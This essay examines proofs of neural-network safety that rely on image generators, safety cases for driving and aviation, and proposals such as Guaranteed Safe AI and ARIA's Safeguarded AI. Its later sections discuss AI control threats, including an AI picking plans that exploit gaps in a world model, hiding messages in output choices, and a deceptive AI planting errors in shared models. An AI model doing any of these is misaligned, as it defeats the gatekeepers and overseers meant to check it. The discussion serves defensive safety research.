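The idea would also work for a proof that uses a generator. If a verifier has proved a range for the estimation error in each cell, a developer can record real images in the new environment and count how many errors fall outside that range. If the generator covers those images, none should, and this test doesn't depend on pixel distance.

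### Measured gaps between generated and real images

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a 2026 survey, defines the reality gap as the difference between something obtained from a simulated or synthetic representation and its real counterpart. It distinguishes this gap from realism, a general resemblance to real observations. Checking coverage requires comparing generated images with particular real ones, because a generator can produce realistic images and still have no counterpart for some real images.

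Recent studies compare generated images with real ones both frame by frame and by overall statistics. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) applies twelve similarity measures to simulated, mixed-reality and real camera images, with 800 images of each kind. *Cam2Sim* (2026) reconstructs a recorded drive with Gaussian splats and renders it from the original viewpoints. Its images were closer to the recording than those of a standard driving simulator in both kinds of comparison. Frame-by-frame scores are more relevant to coverage, because overall statistics would barely change if a generator missed one image in a thousand. Frame-by-frame scores still have to be reported as a distribution, since an average can hide the worst matches.

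Another way to assess a model is to check whether the failures found in it also occur in reality. Akinwande and colleagues cite Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, as showing that failures found in world models transfer to real systems, but that study did not test this. Ward and colleagues trained a world model on normal runs of a two-armed robot that plugs in data-centre cables, then used the model's uncertainty to flag abnormal runs. On average, this method correctly classified 95.1% of the failed runs and 87.9% of the normal ones. The failures happened on the real robot and had not first been found in the world model.

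The evaluation used only nine failed and seven normal runs, plus seven more normal runs to set the threshold. With seven runs, an 85% conformal threshold is the highest of the seven scores, and no finite threshold can guarantee more than 87.5%. Ward and colleagues report that the share of normal runs below the threshold didn't always match the intended 85%, and that their data violate the exchangeability assumption. Such a monitor could still be useful alongside a certificate, because it could warn that the camera images are unlike the training data, but it might also raise false alarms when only the colour of the background has changed.

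Evidence of transfer to the real world is better for a conventional simulator. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes a search in simulation for small changes to an object's shape that make a robot fail to grasp or insert it. The changed shapes also caused failures in tests on real robots.

Transfer from simulation to the real system shows that some simulated failures are real, but coverage requires that real failures also appear in the model. To test this, a developer would collect failures from the real system and check whether the generator can reproduce the images that led to them.

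### Checking the generator or testing the network

Since coverage has to be measured on real images, a developer might as well run the network on those images and count its mistakes. If the proof and the other premises hold, the network is right on every covered image, so it makes at most one mistake per uncovered image. Direct testing therefore limits the error rate at least as tightly as the coverage check does, without needing a generator or a verifier. This objection seems decisive for a fixed classifier used under the same conditions as the sample.

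The generator is more useful when conditions change. Suppose a network fails only on wet roads at dusk, which make up 1 in 20,000 of the available images. A test on 10,000 images will probably include none of them, but a delivery van that works on rainy evenings may encounter these conditions every day. If the latent region includes wet roads at dusk, the verifier must cover them however rare they were in the data, and a complete verifier will find the failure. But the same 10,000 images probably can't show whether the generator draws wet roads at dusk correctly. It may have learned the two conditions separately and combine them badly.

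A generator can also help when the system acts on a sequence of images. In the taxiing problem, the controller updates its steering once a second, so a 16-second run uses 16 images. If at most 3 in 10,000 images are uncovered at each step, a union bound limits the share of runs with any uncovered image to about 0.5%. A developer could get the same limit from about 620 runs without a failure, which would also use about 10,000 images, so the generator saves no data for one controller. But a person can take photographs at the edge of the runway without letting an untested controller steer there. After the controller is retrained, the developer has to repeat the runs but can reuse the photographs, as long as they still represent the states the new controller visits and the new proof allows for the same distance r.

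Incomplete coverage matters much less when the aim is to find faults. A counterexample that shows a plausible street sign reveals a fault in the classifier even if the generator cannot produce half of the world's street signs.

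## Arguing in a safety case that the generator is adequate

The evidence on coverage and labels is always incomplete, so someone has to decide whether it is good enough for a particular use. Developers of safety-critical systems set out the reasons for such a decision in a safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case as evidence and an argument that together support a claim about a system's safety in a particular operating context. Regulations and standards for nuclear power, medical devices and air-traffic control already require safety cases.

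A safety case has four main parts:

- A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the network detects parked vehicles in fog".
- The argument divides a claim into smaller ones and explains why they are enough to establish it.
- Evidence, such as a test report or a verifier's output, supports the smallest claims directly.
- An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on but does not establish, such as "the operator keeps the lens clean".

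### Where the certificate fits

Paterson and colleagues present AMLAS, a six-stage method for building the safety case of a machine-learning component. Each stage has a template for its part of the argument. In the verification stage, an argument that uses a formal proof needs three supporting statements:

1. The verifier has proved the stated property for the network.
2. The property adequately expresses the safety requirement in the operating environment.
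3. The formal model adequately represents the network and its operating environment.

A certificate for a composed network is evidence for the first statement only. Label correctness falls under the second, because a property with wrong labels doesn't express the requirement. The generator's coverage falls under the third, because the proof uses the generator as its model of the environment.

Paterson and colleagues apply the method to a road sign detector. They join the network to a fog model, in which ε sets the fog's strength, and prove for each image in a verification set that fog weaker than a certain ε causes no mistake. In their illustrative plot, the detector stops meeting its accuracy requirement when ε exceeds 0.5. They suggest that the requirement is met if normal operation never involves fog that strong. But the example doesn't convert an ε of 0.5 into metres of visibility or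 compare the modelled fog with real fog, so it provides no evidence for the third statement.

### A worked argument for an obstacle in fog

Suppose a delivery van has to detect a parked vehicle 10 to 40 metres ahead in its lane, in daytime fog with a visibility of at least 100 metres. The generator produces an image from the distance, the visibility and a few latent numbers that determine the rest of the scene. The top claim is that the network detects the vehicle in at least 99.9% of camera images under these conditions. This claim rests on five sub-claims.

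| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate: the network detects the vehicle in every generated image, and in every image whose pixels all lie within r of a generated one | A completed proof for every part of the latent region | None about these images, if the next sub-claim is true |
| Tools: the proof is correct and applies to the network in the van | A second verifier agrees, and both have analysed the final version of the network | The verifiers may share a bug, and the van's computer rounds differently |
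| Coverage: nearly every real image lies within r of a generated image with the same distance and visibility | Fog photographs kept out of training, with measured distances and visibility | The photographs come from few foggy days |
| Labels: each generated image shows a vehicle at the stated distance | People judge random images and measure the vehicle's position in them | They see only a sample, and may disagree about faint vehicles |
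| Conditions: the van drives only when visibility is at least 100 metres | Readings from a visibility sensor | Fog can be thicker a short way ahead |

The tools sub-claim can fail even if the verifier is sound. In Paterson and colleagues' example, a developer has to convert a trained network to a lighter format that stores the weights less precisely, so that it can run on the vehicle's hardware. They recommend repeating the verification activities on that hardware. For a certificate, this means proving the property again for the converted network.

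The label and coverage sub-claims constrain each other. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 5% of its original value, so at distance d and visibility V, fog multiplies contrast by

0.05^(d/V)

Suppose the vehicle's brightness differs from its background by at most 0.5 in clear air, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 40 metres, this maximum difference falls to 0.15 when visibility is 100 metres and to 0.045 when it is 50 metres. Suppose also that r is 0.03 and the developer wants to certify that the network outputs "clear lane" when the lane is empty. At a visibility of 50 metres, the images with and without the vehicle are less than 2r apart, so some images lie within r of both. The network would have to output both answers for those images, which is impossible. With this r, both certificates can hold at 40 metres only if visibility is above about 57 metres.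 A smaller r is needed for a van that has to drive in thicker fog, and this makes coverage harder to establish.

### How one weak sub-claim limits the top claim

Suppose the developer has 3,000 fog photographs, and all of them lie within r of a suitable generated image. If the photographs were independent, the developer could say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of images are uncovered, which would match the 99.9% in the top claim.

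But suppose the photographs come from only 40 foggy mornings. Since photographs from the same morning share their fog and light, the developer may have only 40 independent observations. In that worst case, the limit becomes

1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 7%

The evidence then supports a guarantee for only about 93% of foggy mornings. A third verifier or a proof with a wider margin would not change this figure as long as r stays the same. Raising it to 99% would take about 300 mornings without an uncovered image. Testing the network directly on the photographs would not avoid the problem, because the test would depend on the same 40 mornings.

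### Guidance on synthetic data and formal proofs

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) states in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* that test data for safety-related applications should ideally be real, with synthetic data as a complement where appropriate, for example at the limits of an aircraft's flight envelope. The guidance makes an exception for surrogate models, whose test data may come entirely from a high-fidelity model. This exception does not seem to apply to a camera network, because its inputs in use come from a real camera.

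EASA also considers formal methods a promising way to show that a network is robust in adverse conditions such as snow and fog, but says that they appear to be limited to local evaluations. The taxiing proofs described earlier go further by covering a whole range of aircraft positions, but only for generated images. EASA's objectives for test data and robustness treat synthetic data and formal methods separately, and neither sets a criterion for a generator used inside a proof. AMLAS comes closer by requiring that the formal model represent the operating environment, but its fog example does not show how to meet this requirement.

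Aviation rules for AI are still developing. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing ARP6983/ED-324, a standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning. The draft went out for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), when the two bodies aimed to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025*, published in June 2026, still listed it as under development. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, gives June 2027 as the target for a document of supporting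 information.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a road vehicle's system works as designed but is not good enough at its task, for example because it perceives its surroundings poorly. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* that such standards leave developers to decide how to collect evidence and argue that it is sufficient. The ISO process separates checks on known hazardous scenarios from the search for unknown ones. A certificate for fog would help with the known scenarios, but it can't reveal a hazard that the generator leaves out.

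*Why Defence AI needs synthetic data you can measure, not just generate*, from the defence company Thales, proposes a more specific test of whether synthetic data are good enough for a given use, under given conditions and with a given type of model. In one case, a statistical comparison suggested that synthetic data contained less fine detail than real data, a difference that could affect the many networks that are sensitive to such detail. A developer could make the same comparison between generated and real fog images.

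### How the SMIRK safety case justified its simulator

Ryan, Fetcher and Imai write in *Using simulation* that simulation has become one of the most important ways to assure machine learning in control systems. A published example is Borg and colleagues' safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system. They followed AMLAS, and relied on tests because they considered testing much more mature than formal verification for networks like theirs.

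All of SMIRK's images come from a commercial driving simulator. Borg and colleagues generated 4,928 pedestrian scenarios, using eight pedestrian models and varying their speed, direction and starting position. To argue that the images were relevant, they reviewed the code that generated them. They took the labels from the simulator's record of where each pedestrian was, and inspected a sample of the images by hand.

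This would be weak evidence for a car on a real road, but Borg and colleagues make a narrower claim. SMIRK runs only in the simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. They based their description of the pedestrians it would meet on the simulator's catalogue of objects instead of observations of traffic. They therefore did not have to show that the simulator resembles the world, and their safety case gives little help to anyone who does.

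Borg and colleagues report that, apart from moving clouds, almost nothing in their simulated scenes varied unless they scripted it, so the detector saw few objects that were not pedestrians. Every pedestrian also had the same radar signature. In earlier work, they found that very similar scenarios could give considerably different results in two simulators. A developer could make a similar comparison for a certificate by training a second generator independently and repeating the proof.

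SMIRK also monitors its camera images in operation and rejects those that don't resemble its training data. Such monitoring can provide evidence about coverage after deployment, but it can also reduce safety if it blocks correct detections. In SMIRK's final tests, the monitoring reduced false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23 but increased missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972, out of about 152,000.

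*Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) describes a planned later version of SMIRK that would be trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data and would handle varied weather, curved roads and several pedestrians. Borg and colleagues expect that the parts of the safety case on data and deployment would change the most for a real vehicle.

### People who check the generator

In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) calls for people to validate both the changes a generator has learned and the counterexamples a verifier finds. Robey compares this to industrial practice, where verification teams work with product teams to keep adjusting a specification, but leaves the procedure to future work.

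Reviewers could inspect the van's generator the way Borg and colleagues inspected SMIRK's requirements and data specifications. There, each reviewer examined the document alone, from a perspective that matched their expertise. The reviewers then met to compare findings, the lead authors revised the document, and whoever had found a problem confirmed that the revision solved it. For the generator, one reviewer could check how contrast falls with distance, another could compare blur and noise with those of the real camera, and a driver could judge whether the vehicle is visible.

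Reviewers would also examine each counterexample and decide whether the network, the generator or the specification was at fault. They need to record these decisions because excluding a counterexample can narrow the top claim. If they exclude all fog with visibility below 120 metres, for example, the safety case can no longer claim that the van is safe when visibility is 100 metres.

AMLAS also requires verification to be independent of development, which matters when developers train the network on images from the same generator used in the proof. Suppose the generator makes tail lights too bright in fog. The network may learn to rely on that brightness, and the verifier will then prove that the network detects every generated vehicle. Reviewers are more likely to discover the mistake if a separate team builds the generator for the proof from different photographs.

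### The risk of unearned confidence

A common worry is that people will trust the whole system because one part of the safety argument has been formally proved. In the van example, a manager who hears that the network is "proved to work in fog" may not realise that the proof supports only one of five sub-claims.

Robey replies that a mismatch between a formal specification and reality is common in verification and often unavoidable. This is true, but the mismatch is harder to notice when the specification contains a generator. A railway engineer can read the rule that two trains must never occupy the same section of track and judge whether it is right. Reviewers cannot judge a generator by reading its weights, so they have to rely on samples and measurements.

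A safety case relies mainly on proofs that succeed, although counterexamples make failed proofs useful during development. Robey says that when a proof succeeds, the generator describes a large class of inputs on which the network is known to be robust. The safety case still has to show that this class includes the images the camera will take.

A developer can reduce the risk by stating the top claim only as strongly as the weakest sub-claim allows. For the van, this means reporting a guarantee for about 93% of foggy mornings, with 95% confidence, instead of a proof that the network works in fog. The developer can also report what direct tests on the same photographs would establish without the certificate.

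## What this work shows for proposals to prove AI systems safe in a world model

Some researchers hope to prove the safety of much more powerful AI systems, such as one that runs a power grid. These proofs would also hold only within a model, but the model would have to describe far more than what a camera sees.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and provably safe systems

David Dalrymple and colleagues set out one such proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, in 2024. A later defence of it, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, describes three components:

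- The world model predicts what would happen in the world as a result of each output of the AI system.
- The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
- The verifier checks that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

The AI system acts on the world through a gatekeeper, which passes on the system's outputs only if the verifier approves them. A guarantee might be that a subsystem has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C while it operates. Martinez Suñe, replying to a critic, notes that the specification can contain probabilities, so the approach doesn't rely on a failure rate of zero.

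In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further and argue that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They want computers, drones and DNA synthesis machines to run only code that carries a proof of its own safety. AI would write the code and find the proof, and a small program that AI did not write would check it. One existing proof checker has only 300 lines of code. They expect the deployed code will generally not be a neural network, because the inner workings of neural networks look too messy to verify.

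Tegmark and Omohundro base their argument that only proof would work on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. Since a computer has finitely many states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate the property, which a powerful AI may find. But a "model" in this theorem is any structure that satisfies the axioms. If the axioms describe the world incompletely, the violation may exist only in a structure that differs from the real world. A proof also gives no protection when the real machine doesn't satisfy one of the axioms. The argument is therefore strongest for a computer whose design is fully specified. Tegmark and Omohundro say that physical and social systems can be precisely modelled too, but their list of open problems includes bounding the error of treating a physical device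 as a computation, and building provably valid sensors.

### The generator as a small world model

Verification with a generator has the same structure on a small scale.

| Guaranteed Safe AI | Verification with a generator |
|---|---|
| World model | The generator, plus the equations of motion for a control loop |
| Circumstances considered | The latent region and the range of starting states |
| Safety specification | The correct label, or a condition such as never hitting the obstacle |
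| AI system | The classifier or controller |
| Verifier | Bound propagation with branch and bound |

In both cases the certificate depends on the model and covers only the circumstances considered. Akinwande and colleagues say their own proofs hold for the real system to the extent that the camera model is faithful.

Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI treat the same fact as an objection. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. The camera results support this argument, because the grey emergency braking problem now has a proof or a counterexample for every cell, but its generator produces almost no variation in lighting or scenery.

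A simple bound shows how much this can matter. Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most ε if the model is right, and let q be the probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters. Then

P(harm) ≤ ε + q

If ε is one in a million and q is 1%, the bound is about 1%, and it stays there even if a better proof makes ε a thousand times smaller. For a camera, held-out photographs can at least put an upper limit on how often the generator misses an image. Estimating q is harder for a national power grid, because there is only one and large blackouts are rare.

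### Pressure towards small models

A world model has to be detailed enough to include what matters and simple enough to verify. Akinwande and colleagues say that these requirements often conflict, so they use a very small generator with one physical latent. Geng and colleagues remove the latents and deliberately give up accuracy in the parts of the image that the controller ignores.

That second choice conflicts with a claimed advantage of Guaranteed Safe AI, that developers could build a world model once and reuse it for many AI systems. A model that is accurate only where one controller is sensitive may be wrong where another is sensitive. A reusable model has to be accurate about everything that any of the systems might respond to, which makes it larger and harder to verify.

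Simple models can still be good enough for some purposes. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, and three extra springs in the simulation represented it well enough for the robot to beat most people. The robot can win most of its games despite an occasional bad prediction, but a safety proof needs a limit on how bad the predictions can be, and nobody has proved one for the springs.

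Another way to limit the size of each proof is to verify components separately. For example, one proof might show that a substation keeps its voltage in range as long as the current it receives stays below a limit, and another that the rest of the grid keeps the current below that limit. Engineers then have to check that the second proof doesn't assume the substation's voltage is in range, which would make the argument circular. The generator studies mostly bound the outputs of one composed network, so they provide little evidence on how well this would work.

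### Counterexamples and missing hazards

Counterexamples help people correct a world model, as they do with a generator. A grid engineer could read a predicted sequence of switch failures and see that a safety relay would have interrupted it. Correcting a small model can also be quick. Akinwande and colleagues train theirs in under a minute on one graphics card, although collecting new images takes longer.

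This process mainly corrects models that are too pessimistic. If the grid model leaves out a hazard, the proof succeeds and the verifier returns no counterexample for the engineer to examine. Finding the omission requires someone to observe the hazard in the real grid or think of it.

### Models that only need to be conservative

Andrew Dickson, another critic, argues that any guarantee will apply at best to a simplified and uncertain representation of the world. The defence replies that a simplified model can still support a valid guarantee. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without giving the exact temperature. The proof is valid for the real system as long as the model allows for everything that can really happen. For the same reason, the model doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions, which Dickson considers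 unrealistic to collect.

A generator can also be conservative in this sense. In the two-pixel example, letting each pixel vary by a further 0.225 adds the lamp image that the brightness generator left out. The property then fails, as it should, because the classifier gets the lamp image wrong.

However, a more conservative model also makes true properties harder to prove. When an earlier version of the work by Geng and colleagues allowed for the surrogate's errors, the verifier could prove far fewer cells for the pole on a cart, but almost as many as before for the car on a hill. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that useful conservative models are feasible. The car result shows that this dismissal is too strong, though only for a simple simulation.

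The dispute over DNA synthesis concerns a much harder case. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The defence proposes checking only whether any protein encoded by a virus could help it enter a human cell, by modelling how that protein interacts with each protein on the cell's surface. If none could, the virus can't infect a person, so there is no need to simulate a whole body. The test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, since they have to enter cells too. It is much more realistic than predicting an illness, but it covers only infection, so a sequence that lets bacteria make a toxin could pass.

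People can also read and audit a written model, and they can mark which of its quantities are uncertain. A learned generator usually has neither advantage, so the problems with inspecting a generator don't necessarily apply to a world model made of equations, like the camera formulas described earlier.

### Verifying outputs instead of the AI system

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large to verify. The largest networks in the driving benchmark have 68 million parameters. A gatekeeper may avoid this problem because it can check each proposed action without verifying the network that proposed it.

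The defence describes a design with two controllers, in which a powerful AI acts only while a simpler backup controller could still return the system to safety. For example, a car going 20 metres per second in the emergency braking benchmark travels 1 metre between images and needs about 25 metres to stop with full braking. If the car can't speed up and the obstacle is at least 28 metres away, the gatekeeper can therefore let the AI do anything the car can do for one more step. The proof needs to cover only a short time ahead, which answers Dickson's criticism that guarantees may hold only for short periods.

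But the gatekeeper needs the distance as an input. If the distance is estimated from camera images, someone must still show that the estimate is right in fog or low sun, which is the original problem. A sensor that measures distance directly, such as radar, would avoid the need for an image generator, but it would need its own error model.

### People and adversaries

An AI system may propose plans that exploit gaps in the world model, whereas nothing in the camera studies selects weather to exploit gaps in the generator. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the plans that a verifier would approve is harmful because of an omission in the world model. If the AI's choice of plans were unrelated to the omission, about 1 in 10,000 of its plans would cause harm. But an AI that knew of the omission and was trying to cause harm could choose a harmful plan every time, so random testing can't put a limit on this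 risk.

If a grid model leaves out transformer overheating, plans that overload a transformer may look cheapest, and an AI that minimises cost will tend to choose them even if it intends no harm.

The defence suggests requiring a proof that the approved solution is the only one that meets the specification. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so its choice would convey at most one bit of information. Where several solutions are acceptable, the gatekeeper could limit the number of options, because a free choice among 1,024 delivery schedules, for example, can convey 10 bits. Either restriction would make it harder for an AI to hide a message in its output, but neither would correct the world model, so the only plan that meets the specification may still overload the transformer.

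Human behaviour is even harder to bound. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* says the approach suits domains with well-understood science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Yet it also argues for containing advanced AI partly because such systems might exploit human psychology. A commenter asks how anyone could write a conservative model of psychology. Restricting the AI to outputs that a verifier can check avoids the need for such a model, but the commenter also asks how much economically valuable work the AI could then do.

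A monitor can provide some protection when conditions fall outside the model, by comparing observations with the model's predictions and switching to a backup if they disagree. This tests the assumption on which the guarantee depends. A commenter objects that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless, but that is true only of an unconditional guarantee. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, also presents a mathematical proof, based on Gödel's reasoning about incompleteness, in support of continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Monitoring helps only if the deviation appears in time and a safe fallback exists, as when a taxiing aircraft can stop. It would not help after the release of a virus, which nobody can recall.

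### ARIA's move towards software

The best-known programme based on these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million effort by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA originally planned to build a gatekeeper from scientific world models and mathematical proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that the programme cancelled the next phase of its machine-learning work because general AI models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the abilities that the programme had planned to develop.

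The new director, Ammann, reports in the May 2026 thesis *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million moved from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. The thesis also says that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency dropped a planned funding call for systems that combine software with physical processes, though existing projects continue.

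The stated reasons for the change are urgency and faster feedback in information technology, so it doesn't show that verification of physical systems failed. But it moves the programme to an area where the world model is much easier to get right, because a processor's manual specifies what each instruction should do. There is no comparable specification of what a camera will see in fog. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

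### What AI-written proofs change

AI has greatly reduced the effort that formal proof takes. Formally verifying software used to take experts years. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The mathematician Levent Alpöge also worked with Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

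The Riemann hypothesis is about numbers, so once its formal statement is right, it doesn't have to match any physical system. Software proofs depend on more assumptions. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The proof has about 6.5 million lines and rests on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and rules for how the processor behaves. A computer checks the proof, but people must judge whether those 26,000 lines are right. An expert can at least read and judge each line, which isn't possible with a generator's weights.

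Proofs that need less computation could also help with systems that use cameras. AI can write faster verifiers and search for mathematical shortcuts. Ammann gives the example of Lyapunov functions, which assign each state a number that falls as the system runs. If a system halves its state x at every step, x² falls to a quarter of its value each time, so a system that starts between −2 and 2 never leaves that range. Proving this requires checking one inequality instead of following the system through every step. When the controller uses a camera, the inequality has to hold for every image the generator can produce in each state, so the verifier still has to bound the generator's output, but only over one step.

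Easier proofs reduce ε in the earlier bound but do not directly affect q. The delivery van's developer would still have photographs from only 40 foggy mornings. However, developers currently keep generators small partly because larger ones are too hard to verify. If AI makes larger generators verifiable, developers can include more kinds of weather and more detailed scenes, which may indirectly reduce q. Ammann expects that as proof becomes easier, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and wants better tools for people to audit them.

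### Using AI to build and test the model

AI may also help develop the world model. The defence of Guaranteed Safe AI proposes an assistant that drafts parts of a formal model, suggests changes and finds implications that would surprise a human expert. Other systems could search the scientific literature for competing hypotheses. The defence warns against automating all of this work, because a mistaken or deceptive AI could put errors into the model that everyone else relies on.

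Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs but doubts that it will help enough with modelling and specification before dangerous systems arrive. That doubt now looks too pessimistic for software, because Chaudhuri and colleagues used an AI agent to write the specifications for Signal under human guidance.

AI can draft a model of a physical system quickly, but testing the model still takes measurements. AI could make each measurement more useful by choosing where to take it. If two candidate fog models agree at 20 metres and disagree at 40, photographs taken at 40 metres will be more useful for finding out which one is wrong. Some of the necessary knowledge isn't in any data set. To model pharmaceutical supply chains, for example, a team funded by ARIA interviewed more than 80 people who work in them.
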